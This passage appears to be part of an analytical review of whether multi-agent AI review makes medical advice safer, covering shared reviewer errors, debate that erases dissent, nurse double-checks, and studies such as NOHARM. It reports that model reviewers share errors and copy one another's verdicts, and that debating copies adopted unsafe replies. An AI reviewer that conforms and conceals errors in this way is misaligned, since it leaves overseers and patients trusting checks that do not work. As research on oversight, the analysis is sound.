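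Chen studied a much larger group of 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on their pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and a few faulty answer keys would inflate the measured rate. A developer with a reviewer panel should therefore count the errors that all reviewers miss on labelled cases, instead of estimating that number from pairwise correlations.

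The usual remedy is to use reviewers from different model families. Lu and colleagues found that models gain more from an unrelated checker than from checking their own work, but this doesn't show that two reviewers should be unrelated to each other. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read a verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

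The small effect follows from the formula. For two reviewers that each miss 20%, a fall in correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint misses from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the reviewer from the other family misses 25% instead, joint misses rise back to 9.5%. Individual pairs in the study ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether its members came from different families.

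Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no expert. A developer asks both reviewers separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "this dose is above the daily limit" and "this dose is within the daily limit". If both reviewers accept both claims, they share at least one error. When the models gave their verdicts as text, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of shared errors. It can't expose the rest, in which both reviewers consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

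### Agreement before and after discussion

Five independent approvals are much stronger evidence that an answer is safe than five approvals given after the reviewers have talked. Suppose 2% of answers are harmful, and each reviewer passes 20% of the harmful ones and 95% of the good ones. Among answers approved by one reviewer, about one in 230 is harmful. Among those approved by five independent reviewers, it is about one in 120,000. If the other four adopt the first reviewer's verdict, the figure stays at one in 230. Real reviewers' errors are correlated, so even before they talk the figure is somewhere between these two, and discussion can move it closer to one in 230.

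In the PACE experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, accepting unanimous answers without a human check would have let through about seven times as many wrong answers after debate (16.4% of questions) as after five independent draws (2.4%). Calibration error, the average gap between a system's confidence and its accuracy, was 0.271 after debate and 0.079 for the independent draws.

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) tracked individual votes as seven models from seven providers judged whether computer programs were correct, first alone and then after seeing the others' verdicts and short extracts of their reasoning. On the 291 programs for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round, one round of debate raised unanimity from 39.5% to 95.2%. Accuracy rose from 91.8% to 92.4%, a gain of two programs. Eight of the panel's 24 wrong verdicts were unanimous before the debate, and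 all 22 of its wrong verdicts were unanimous after three rounds.

Shu concludes that debate erased the dissent that had flagged two-thirds of the errors. That overstates the loss on these 291 programs, because about 60% of all verdicts had been split. Split verdicts were wrong 9% of the time and unanimous ones 7%, so dissent was a weak warning. Close votes were more informative, since across all 600 programs in the first round, the majority was wrong on 35% of four-to-three votes and 14.5% of the rest. Only ten of the 291 programs had votes that close, because unreadable replies had removed many of the difficult cases, and none were left after two rounds of debate.

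Persuasion explains little of the convergence. When Shu asked each judge to reconsider without seeing the others' verdicts, unanimity rose 80% as much as it did in the full debate. Showing the other judges' verdicts without their reasons produced 91% of the rise. When random verdicts replaced the real ones, about nine in ten changed verdicts moved towards the fake majority. A panel can therefore lose much of its disagreement just because each judge is asked to reconsider.

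*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports a smaller effect from reconsidering alone. On questions where a group started divided, 94% to 99% of groups were unanimous after twelve rounds of debate, compared with about 36% after twelve rounds of private reflection. Among groups that began with a two-to-one split and became unanimous, 73% to 83% settled on the initial majority's answer. Unanimous wrong answers also came most often from the initial majority.

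Discussion can still be useful when one agent has a fact or a sound objection that the others lack. To keep this benefit without losing the reviewers' independent judgments, a developer can store every verdict before any exchange, base confidence on those verdicts, and use the discussion to find specific objections that a person or a program can check. The timing of outside checks also matters. When Shu replaced one judge's vote with the result of running some test cases, doing so before the debate corrected two wrong decisions. Doing so afterwards corrected none, because a single vote could no longer change the result.

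### Identical and mixed agents on harmful requests

*Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on requests designed to draw out harmful replies. When all the agents were copies of the same model, debate made harmful replies more likely than a single direct answer did, but less likely than having one model repeatedly revise its own reply. Groups that mixed models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families did better, and their harmful replies became less frequent as the debate went on.

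Yang, Yi and colleagues attribute the difference to what agents copied. Identical agents tended to adopt a reply that was unsafe but helpful, whereas agents in mixed groups adopted safe replies from the others. This fits the evidence on shared errors, since when a model misjudges a request, its copies are likely to misjudge it too and leave the error uncorrected. But a mixed group may also do better just because it contains a safer model, so it should be compared with its safest member working alone. The main measure was the share of harmful requests that got a harmful reply, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. A group could also improve on this measure by refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

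### What hospitals found when a second nurse checks

Hospitals have relied on second checks for decades, especially for high-risk drugs. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of these three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no significant link, and the third measured only how often nurses carried out the checks. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients. The review found insufficient evidence that a second check reduces errors or harm.

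Second checks may still work, even though the evidence is insufficient. The good study that found no significant link was a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, in which 33% of the double-checking pairs noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9% in the single-check group. The sample was too small to be sure the difference was real, and the two groups handled different drugs. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied to the review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*, which accepts that good studies are scarce but defends selective use of independent checks.

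In a primed check, one nurse tells the other what to expect, for example by reading out the dose she has calculated, so the second check is not independent. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a children's hospital. Nurses nearly always carried out the double-checks that hospital policy required, but rarely did so independently. Errors were no less frequent or severe with primed checks than with single checks. Westbrook and colleagues put the average double-check at 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

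Errors were fewer and less serious where nurses double-checked without being required to, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study. Nurses might pay more attention when they choose to double-check, or those who choose to might be more careful anyway, and an observational study can't separate these explanations.

A scaffold primes its second reviewer whenever it passes along the first reviewer's verdict or the writer's assurance that the draft has been checked. This is easier to avoid in software than on a busy ward, because the program can give each reviewer only the question, the draft and the reference documents. Doing so removes the priming but not the errors that both models learned in training.

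### Removing one layer at a time

A layer-removal test shows what each review layer adds to a given system. The evaluator collects a fixed set of drafts, has blinded experts label them, and runs every layer on every draft, including drafts that an earlier layer would have blocked. The evaluator withholds each layer's verdict from the others, unless the real system shares verdicts and the evaluator also wants to measure the effect of sharing them. The experts have to label the drafts that every layer passed as well as the flagged ones, because otherwise the evaluator can't find the errors that all the layers missed.

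Here are invented results for a medication assistant with three layers, each of which can block an answer. The results cover 200 harmful drafts and 1,000 good ones.

| Layer | Harmful drafts caught | Caught by no other layer | Good drafts flagged | Flagged by no other layer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Drug-interaction database | 100 | 16 | 10 | 8 |
| First model reviewer | 154 | 6 | 50 | 24 |
| Second model reviewer | 150 | 4 | 60 | 34 |

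Together, the layers catch 180 harmful drafts and flag 93 good ones. The database has the lowest recall, but removing it would let the most harmful drafts through, because it catches 16 that both models miss. The second model reviewer catches 75% of the harmful drafts, but the other layers together miss only four of those. In use, with 2% of answers harmful, the second reviewer would stop about four more harmful answers in every 10,000 and block about 330 more good ones.

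Removing layers only one at a time can mislead when two of them overlap. Removing either model reviewer alone loses at most six catches, but removing both loses 80, so the one-at-a-time results could wrongly suggest that the system needs neither. The evaluator should therefore calculate the results for every combination of layers, eight in this case, which takes no further model calls because the verdicts are already stored.

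This calculation works only for layers that pass or block a draft. If a layer revises the text, removing it changes the input to later layers, so the evaluator has to rerun the rest of the pipeline from the same first drafts. The evaluator needs several reruns to separate the layer's effect from random variation. Experts then rate the final answers, because a later layer may repair what an earlier one damaged.

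A second model reviewer may catch harmful drafts that the first missed and still not be the best use of tokens. Evaluators should compare it with two simpler alternatives: running the first reviewer twice, and making the first reviewer stricter until it flags as many good drafts as the pair does. If either alternative catches as many harmful drafts as the pair, the second model adds no benefit over a simpler change.

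The counts behind these comparisons are usually small. Four unique catches among 200 harmful drafts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%, so a developer who wants to rank similar layers needs far more harmful drafts. Planting errors produces them quickly, but reviewers may catch planted errors more easily than real ones, as in Mahmud's hardware test. Real failures from past use are a better source if they include errors that patients or pharmacists reported, not only those the existing reviewers caught.

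## What do the medical studies that report safer output show?

The medical studies show that a second model's review can raise the safety scores of written advice, but the gain may come from extra compute, better prompts or a stronger model rather than from agents working together. None of the three studies below gave a single model the same measured budget as the team, and none followed patients. Studies covered earlier have similar gaps. Ghafoor and colleagues used the same evaluators to guide the revisions and score them, and Klang and colleagues had their single agent do up to eighty tasks in one conversation. The headache scaffold could make eight or more model calls, while its baseline made one.

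The fullest evidence comes from NOHARM, a benchmark of harm in medical advice introduced in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). Wu and colleagues posted the paper in December 2025 and revised it heavily in July 2026, and the two versions compare teams with single models differently.

### How NOHARM scores harm

The benchmark has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties. Each case began as an electronic consultation at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice about a patient. The researchers changed details to hide patients' identities, and kept a case only if every specialist who reviewed it approved.

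The researchers listed what a doctor might do in each case by asking eight language models for both good and bad recommendations. Merging near-duplicates left 4,249 options, about 42 per case. Three physicians rated each option from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings. A rating of 7 to 9 means the doctor should take the action, and leaving it out risks mild harm at 7, moderate harm at 8 and severe harm at 9. A rating of 1 to 3 means the doctor should not take the action, and taking it risks severe harm at 1 and mild harm at 3. Ratings of 4 to 6 are for uncertain cases.

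Harm counts as severe only if all three raters call it severe. If the woman on warfarin were one of the cases and the raters scored "seek emergency care for black stools" 9, 9 and 8, omitting that advice would count as moderate harm.

The main score in the July version is an F1 score that weights mild, moderate and severe harms at 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a case has three required actions, and omitting one would do moderate harm while omitting either of the others would do mild harm, for a total weight of 10. An answer that misses only one of the mild-harm actions covers 90% of the weight, and an answer that misses only the moderate-harm action covers 20%. Any severe error makes the whole case score zero. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because the ranking of models stayed stable under them, so the weights don't measure how patients would compare these harms.

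An automated grader finds the actions in each answer and matches them to the list, and another model call corrects its mistakes. On 1,410 labels, the grader's agreement with three physicians was 0.804 by weighted Cohen's kappa, compared with 0.784 among the physicians themselves, so it matches actions about as reliably as another physician would. Its job is also easier than most judge models', because people have already decided how harmful each action is. But the agreement figure pools all the labels, so it can't show whether the grader is equally accurate on answers from teams and from single models.

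An answer loses points for each listed action it wrongly omits, but not for recommending something dangerous that is not on the list. A team could therefore introduce a new kind of bad advice without lowering its score.

The July version adds ten variants of each case, with details changed in ways that should not affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks. Answers to versions of the same case tend to succeed or fail together, with a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.85, so the 1,100 tasks carry about as much information as 115 to 185 unrelated ones. That is too few to show that a team halves a rare harm, since by the earlier calculation, detecting a fall from 4% to 2% takes about 390 questions even at best.

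### Most severe errors are omissions

In the July results, individual models risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors. Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical answer that recommends nothing, and it risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model they evaluated.

A reviewing agent that can only delete or block advice cannot repair an omission, so even if it removed every dangerous recommendation, it would eliminate less than a fifth of the severe errors. To eliminate more, a reviewer has to notice what is missing and add it.

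The share of omissions depends partly on the scoring. The grader may count an action as missing when the answer only implies it, and dangerous advice outside the list doesn't count. Both push the share of omissions up. But the gap between 80% and 20% is large, and Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) also found mostly omissions in *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation*, a small study with a different scoring method.

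If most of the harm comes from leaving things out, an obvious alternative to adding an agent is to ask for more complete advice. Wu and colleagues found that prompts encouraging completeness improved general-purpose models but made four clinical tools worse. Those tools, which look up medical sources before they answer, still did better as a group than the four top-scoring general models, with or without the prompts. A hospital considering a team of general models should therefore compare it with one well-prompted model and with a clinical search tool.

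### The eight-point gain in the December version

The December version reported that three-agent teams were 8.0 points safer than single models. The researchers scored 176 single models and teams, then compared the top five of each kind.

Choosing the top systems after seeing the scores inflates both groups' averages, and it inflates the larger group's average more. If all the systems were equally safe and chance moved each score with a standard deviation of two points, the top five out of 30 would average about 2.9 points above their true level, and the top five out of 100 about 4.0. The larger group would seem 1.1 points safer through luck alone. Luck on this scale would explain only a small part of the 8.0-point difference, but a hospital still couldn't tell from a comparison of top systems what it would gain by adding reviewers to the model it already uses.

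The instructions also differed, since only the reviewing agents were told to avoid harm. A single model given the same instruction might have closed some of the gap.

The researchers also did not match compute. In the earlier examples, the prompt has 600 tokens and each answer has 400. With those lengths, a three-agent chain in which each agent reads everything the previous ones wrote uses 1,000 + 1,400 + 1,800 = 4,200 tokens, or 4.2 times as many as a single answer.

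Some of the December teams used one model in every role, and these are the most useful controls in that version. A same-model team makes as many calls as a mixed team and has the same harm-avoidance prompt, so neither factor can explain the difference if the mixed team is safer. The remaining explanation is the choice of models. They may catch different mistakes, or one of them may be better than the others. A same-model team built from the strongest member would help separate these two possibilities.

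Results from same-model teams are less informative when the team is compared with a single answer from that model. The team has both more calls and an extra harm-avoidance prompt, so a gain could come from either. This comparison lacks a control in which one model has that prompt from the start and uses as many tokens as the team to write several drafts.

### The July version compares teams with their best member

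Wu and colleagues tested three arrangements for revising answers: self-review, a serial chain in which a second model revises the first model's answer, and a parallel ensemble (a mixture-of-agents). Each later agent received the full input and output of the earlier ones.

They compared each team with its best member working alone. This is a much better comparison than the one in December, because a team can no longer look good just by including a strong model.

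Against this baseline, teaming did not always help. The gains depended on a strong final reviewer, and every top-scoring team ended with GPT-5.5. Wu and colleagues warn that combining models without regard to their order or relative strength can make the advice worse. This fits the repair-and-damage formula. The user receives the last model's answer, and if that model is weaker than the writer, it can repair few errors and can spoil many good recommendations.

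The clearest effect size is for the choice of reviewer. Systems scored 2.6 points higher on average when a model reviewed a different model's answer than when it reviewed its own. Avoiding a severe error in four more cases out of 100 would add a similar amount, 2.8 points, if an ordinary case scores 70 out of 100 and a case with a severe error scores 0.

This is also the closest NOHARM comes to a comparison at equal compute. Both arrangements use two calls, one to write a draft and one to review it and write the final answer. Their costs may still differ, since some models write more or are priced higher than others. The 2.6-point gain is consistent with the evidence that models are poor at catching their own mistakes, but part of it could come from the other model writing a better first draft.

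A team's gain over its best member varies with the final model, and Wu and colleagues chart these gains in groups instead of giving one overall effect. They also compare the three highest-scoring teams with GPT-5.5 alone, and choosing teams by their scores again favours the teams. They tested only a sample of possible teams because the number of combinations grows so fast. A follow-up should choose one team in advance and test it on new cases.

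The paper gives no token counts or costs for any arrangement. With the lengths used above, an ensemble with two writers and one combining call uses 3,800 tokens. A simple control would have GPT-5.5 write both drafts and then combine them, using the same number of tokens. If the control did as well as the ensemble, including the other model would have no benefit.

So the July version supports a narrower claim than the December one. A strong model can improve another model's draft, and does so somewhat better than it improves its own. It is still unclear whether the improvement is worth the tokens, and I expect that to depend on how good the single model already is.

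### What 101 physicians did with good advice

The July version includes a randomised study of how doctors use AI advice. In it, 101 physicians in general fields such as family and emergency medicine each wrote plans for six of the cases. They could use only conventional resources, such as internet searches and reference works, for two cases, a chat window with GPT-5.4 for another two, and anything they liked for the other two. The order varied between physicians, and the same automated grader scored the plans.

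The main analysis compared physicians by assigned arm, whether or not they used the AI. Plans scored modestly higher in both arms that allowed AI, but physicians with AI still scored below the leading models working alone. The difference in scores was larger when comparing physicians who used AI with those who did not. Wu and colleagues treat that result as exploratory, because the choice to use AI may be related to a physician's skill or the difficulty of the case.

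Wu and colleagues examined 222 cases in which a physician had consulted GPT-5.4, and frequently found an appropriate action in the chat that was missing from the physician's plan. They calculate that plans with these suggestions added would have outperformed both the physicians and the AI. This is a best case, because the calculation uses experts' ratings to pick out the good suggestions, and a physician at work doesn't have those ratings.

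A safety score for the model's text would not have shown this loss. If a reviewing agent adds a warning about black stools and the doctor leaves it out of the plan, the output is safer but the woman's care is the same. Even a better plan may not lead to better health, as the Kenyan trial found. The study of 101 physicians scored written plans and did not follow any patients. It also tested a single model, so it can't show whether physicians would benefit more from a team of agents.

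Physicians who have just seen GPT-5.4 list follow-up tests may remember to list them when they work on the next case without it. This carryover would make the gain from using the AI look smaller than it was. The grader may also mark down physicians who leave obvious steps unstated, which would exaggerate the models' lead over them.

### A stroke framework with several changes at once

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, tested a scaffold for acute ischaemic stroke, in which a blocked vessel cuts off blood to part of the brain. The system had to recommend a drug to dissolve the clot, a procedure to remove it, or standard medical treatment, unless it decided that the patient did not have this kind of stroke.

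Averaged over the models, the scaffold raised a five-point safety score from 3.70 to 4.01. Omissions fell from 38.5% to 24.5% of cases, and invented content fell from 33.6% to 20.6%. The test used real cases from two hospitals and published case reports, which makes it more realistic than exam questions.

Yan and colleagues compared the scaffold with one free-text answer from the same model. The scaffold differed in three ways: DeepSeek-R1 first summarised the case, a prompt then led the model through four reasoning steps based on clinical guidelines, and the model chose from four fixed answers. The reasoning steps raised the accuracy of treatment recommendations by 6.3 points, the fixed answers by 3.8 and the summary by 0.6.

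Those contributions add up to 10.7 points, close to the scaffold's average gain of 11.4 across the six main models. Only the summary clearly requires passing one call's output to another. The steps and the answer options could go into a single prompt, so one agent might achieve nearly all of the accuracy gain. The summary helped more on a second task, classifying the cause of the stroke, where it added 4.1 points.

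Yan and colleagues did not report the same breakdown for safety, so the cause of the fall in omissions is unknown. A model that has to work through four guideline steps will probably mention more of the relevant facts, with or without another agent. The counts also aren't weighted by severity, so a case that omits a contraindication counts the same as a case with a trivial gap.

Scoring also differed between the arms. An automated grader had to interpret the single model's free text, while the scaffold's answers came from a fixed list. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the grader may have misjudged ambiguous text, which would count against the single model. Anyone rating the answers would also have known from their format which system wrote them.

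The study was publicly registered in November 2024, before its prospective part began. The registration lists accuracy as the primary outcome and safety as a secondary one, so the safety figures deserve more caution. The headline gain of 18.9% is a relative increase. The abstract applies it to both tasks, but it matches only the treatment results. For identifying the cause of the stroke, the relative gain averages about 9%.

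In a further experiment with twelve physicians, correct treatment decisions rose from 73.1% without the AI to 88.6% with it. The control group had no AI, so the result can't show whether the scaffold helped more than plain DeepSeek-R1 would have. The description of the experiment is also hard to reconcile with its statistics. According to the paper, each of the 161 patients was judged once, by one physician. With 161 decisions, the 95% interval for the odds ratio of 2.86 would run from roughly 1.2 to 6.7, but the reported interval is 2.27 to 3.60. An interval that narrow would require about 2,000 decisions, roughly the number twelve physicians would make if each judged every patient.

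### A single agent that reasons in steps

The therapy study by Wu, Chen and colleagues is by far the smallest of the three, with four cases, but it has the best-designed comparator. All the patients had several conditions whose treatments could conflict. Four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, wrote treatment plans in three ways:

- In the plain version, the model acted as a general practitioner and proposed a plan directly.
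- In the single-agent version, it first listed the clinical goals, matched the current drugs to them and looked for conflicts.
- In the team version, it took the same steps and could then call in specialist agents, who discussed the conflicts for up to five rounds.

The single agent and the team began with the same steps, so the difference between their results shows what the specialists added. The difference between the team and the plain version also includes the effect of those steps, so it can't be attributed to the specialists alone.

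In one case, a 67-year-old woman on warfarin had a urinary infection, and her doctor had prescribed trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that interacts with warfarin. With the plain prompt, all four models left the interaction in place. With the reasoning steps, all four removed it by replacing the antibiotic with nitrofurantoin. The teams of specialists made the same replacement, so they did no better here than a single model given the reasoning steps.

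Wu, Chen and colleagues conclude that a single agent with intermediate reasoning can perform as well as a team. In two of the four cases, the two versions did about equally well. For the other two, the table shows how many of the six recommended actions each plan covered. An action with inaccurate details counts as half.

| Case and model | Plain | Single agent with steps | Team |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
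| Kidney disease and irregular heartbeat: Qwen2.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Kidney disease and irregular heartbeat: GPT-4o | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Kidney disease and irregular heartbeat: DeepSeek-V3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Kidney disease and irregular heartbeat: Mistral | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Recent heart stent and urgent surgery: Qwen2.5 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Recent heart stent and urgent surgery: GPT-4o | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Recent heart stent and urgent surgery: DeepSeek-V3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
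| Recent heart stent and urgent surgery: Mistral | 3 | 3 | 5.5 |

The team covered more than the single agent in four of these eight comparisons and matched it in the other four. That is more favourable to teams than the study's conclusion suggests. But if the two versions were equally good, one of them would still win all four untied comparisons by chance about one time in eight. The team also had more compute. Four untied comparisons are too few to establish that the versions are equal or that either is better.

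Discussion within the teams also sometimes introduced inaccurate details. In an earlier design, every specialist proposed a full plan at the start and the program merged them. The merged plans included unnecessary drugs and created new conflicts. Wu, Chen and colleagues dropped that design and called in specialists only for conflicts the general practitioner had already found.

Some outcomes were easy to check, such as the number of drug interactions in the final plan. In the kidney case, the four plain plans introduced seven interactions in total, the single-agent plans three, and the team plans two. Others needed judgement, and one of the study's own clinicians decided whether advice outside the reference answer was right or wrong.

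### What each study establishes

| Study | Comparator | Compute | Scoring and planning | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOHARM teams, December 2025 | Top five single models | Not matched | Expert ratings of listed actions; winners picked by score | The best teams, with a harm-avoidance prompt, scored safer than the best single answers |
| Wu and colleagues, teams, July 2026 | Best member alone, and self-review | Not reported; two calls each for self-review and two-model chains | Expert ratings, applied by an automated grader | Some teams with a strong final model improve advice, while others make it worse |
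| Wu and colleagues, 101 physicians | The same physicians with conventional resources | Not relevant to the question | Same grader; main outcome and analysis by assigned arm | Access to one model modestly improves written plans, and physicians omit many good suggestions |
| Yan and colleagues | One free-text answer | Not matched | Different answer formats; registered, with safety as a secondary outcome | A package of guideline steps, fixed answers and a summary improves accuracy and safety ratings |
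| Wu, Chen and colleagues | One agent with the same reasoning steps | Not matched | Reference answers and a clinician from the study; four cases | Reasoning steps can remove a dangerous drug interaction without a team |
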